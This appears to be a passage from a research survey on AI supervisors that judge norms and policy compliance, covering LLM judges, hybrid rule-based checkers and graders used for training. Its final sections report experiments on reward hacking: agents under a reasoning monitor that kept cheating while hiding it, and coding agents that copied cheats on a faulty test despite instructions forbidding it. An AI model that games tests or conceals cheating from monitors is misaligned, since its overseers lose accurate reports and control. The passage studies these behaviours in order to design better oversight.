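A model that judges violations of unwritten norms has to rely on what it learned in training. This should be easiest for familiar norms. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on stories and pictures about everyday norms such as not littering. The models had more trouble with norms about enforcement, where a bystander scolds other bystanders for not scolding the offender.

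Norms that differ between societies are harder for models to judge. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases the finding in its title on tests of GPT-5 and three later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A supervisor with this weakness would judge behavior by roughly the same norms in every society. Models can also be too strict. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), the open models rated situations as more wrong than people did, while most of the commercial ones came close to human ratings. Models also expected observers to intervene in situations where most people do nothing.

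*Cultural Compass* (2026) proposes first selecting the norms that apply to a situation, then looking for violations. In its demonstration, a language model judged replies from three language models and found fewer violations of norms from the United States, Britain and Sweden than of norms from China and South Korea. But this comparison is unreliable if the judge interprets Korean norms poorly.

Even a judge that applies norms perfectly needs the facts, which is another form of the labelling problem that symbolic supervisors face. Suppose an agent emails a confidential document to an outside partner, but nothing in the agent's record shows that the document is confidential. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) argues that a model can't reliably detect such a breach from the conversation alone. It proposes a program that simulates the action on a map of the organisation's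 documents, contacts and projects, then checks whether the result breaks a rule.

### Letting a logic decide

Hybrid supervisors use a language model only where they must handle ordinary language, and a logic to reach the verdict. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reviews documents for an organisation. It first has a model turn each policy into a formal rule and a set of factual questions. For each document, a model then answers the questions and quotes evidence, and a symbolic program applies the rule to the answers. In the taxi's supervisor, a model could similarly answer "is there parking nearby?" from a camera image, and the argument graph would determine whether the exemption holds. If the verdict was wrong, an engineer could then tell whether the model had misread the image or the norm was badly written.

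*VEPA* (2026) divides the work similarly for agents. A small language model converts each action into a structured record, and formal rules then allow or refuse the action. If no rule applies, the system abstains. It also learns new rules from its failures, but a new rule must not contradict an existing one or overturn earlier correct decisions. Both of these safeguards would be useful for any norm base that several people edit.

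Translating text into rules remains a weak point. *NOMOS* (2026) examined rules that language models had extracted from the policies of simulated customer-service agents, and concluded that the rules are not safe to enforce mechanically. Most of the defects were of a few recurring kinds, which a simple program could detect by comparing each rule with a description of the agent's tools, without using another language model. One defect concerned behaviour and required recordings of the agent at work to find.

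A language model could also draft the stakeholder models that π-NoCCHIO and Jiminy need, for example by listing the arguments that the police might raise about a taxi stop. It would also have to decide which arguments attack each other. The exception errors in *SafePyramid* are a reason for caution here, because recognising that an exception waives a rule is much the same task. A person should therefore check the result, as with the graphs that ARIA learns. This check happens before the supervisor is used, and any correction applies to every later case.

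Many violations in customer service are omissions, such as not offering insurance before a booking. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks each action that would change a customer's records. If a required step is missing, it blocks the action and tells the agent which step or question comes next. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the whole policy into a map of permitted procedures. After each user message, a language model locates the conversation on the map and suggests the next compliant step.

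With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, *PolicyGuide* raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.62 on a reliability test that requires the agent to succeed in all four attempts. On telecom tasks, which follow the strictest procedures, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. *PolicyGuide* gives the agent some of the foresight that a filter on single actions lacks, provided someone has mapped the procedure.

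### Verdicts as a training signal

Developers can also use a language model's verdicts to train other models. They write a specification of good behaviour, the grader model scores each answer against it, and the scores serve as rewards. Changing the specification is easier than collecting new human ratings, but the trained model inherits the grader's mistakes.

How a specification combines its criteria matters as much here as it does for norms. A second guard project, *AdaGuard* (2026), grades the reasoning of judges. It scores the step from policy to verdict on three criteria: whether the conclusion follows from the analysis (40% of the weight), whether the judge found the deciding fact (35%), and whether it kept to the rules in the policy (25%). A judge that gets 5 out of 5 on the first two but 1 on the third, because it applied a rule that isn't in the policy, still has a weighted average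 of 4 out of 5. For a normative supervisor, it would make more sense to treat the third criterion as a requirement.

Training against a judge can also make the judge less informative. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. Once the monitor's verdicts became part of the reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but their reasoning no longer revealed it. Developers therefore have a reason to use at least one judge only for checking, not for training.

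### Rejected violations can still spread

A verdict might discourage other agents that see it. Vaid tested this with agents that solved programming problems in teams. One test of their code was faulty, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether each solution had been accepted.

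In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat, although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". In a separate experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this to 68%. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, but that the record also shows agents a method that works, which they can still see after a rejection withdraws the permission. If so, a supervisor should record a violation for its engineers without showing the details to other agents.

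Warnings from honest teammates helped more, at least when nobody had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. That number fell to 12 with one message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two messages. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

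Every task included a test that no honest solution could pass, which may have made cheating unusually likely. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents had already finished training, so they didn't learn from the reviewer's verdicts. An agent that loses reward for every rejected solution during training might respond differently.
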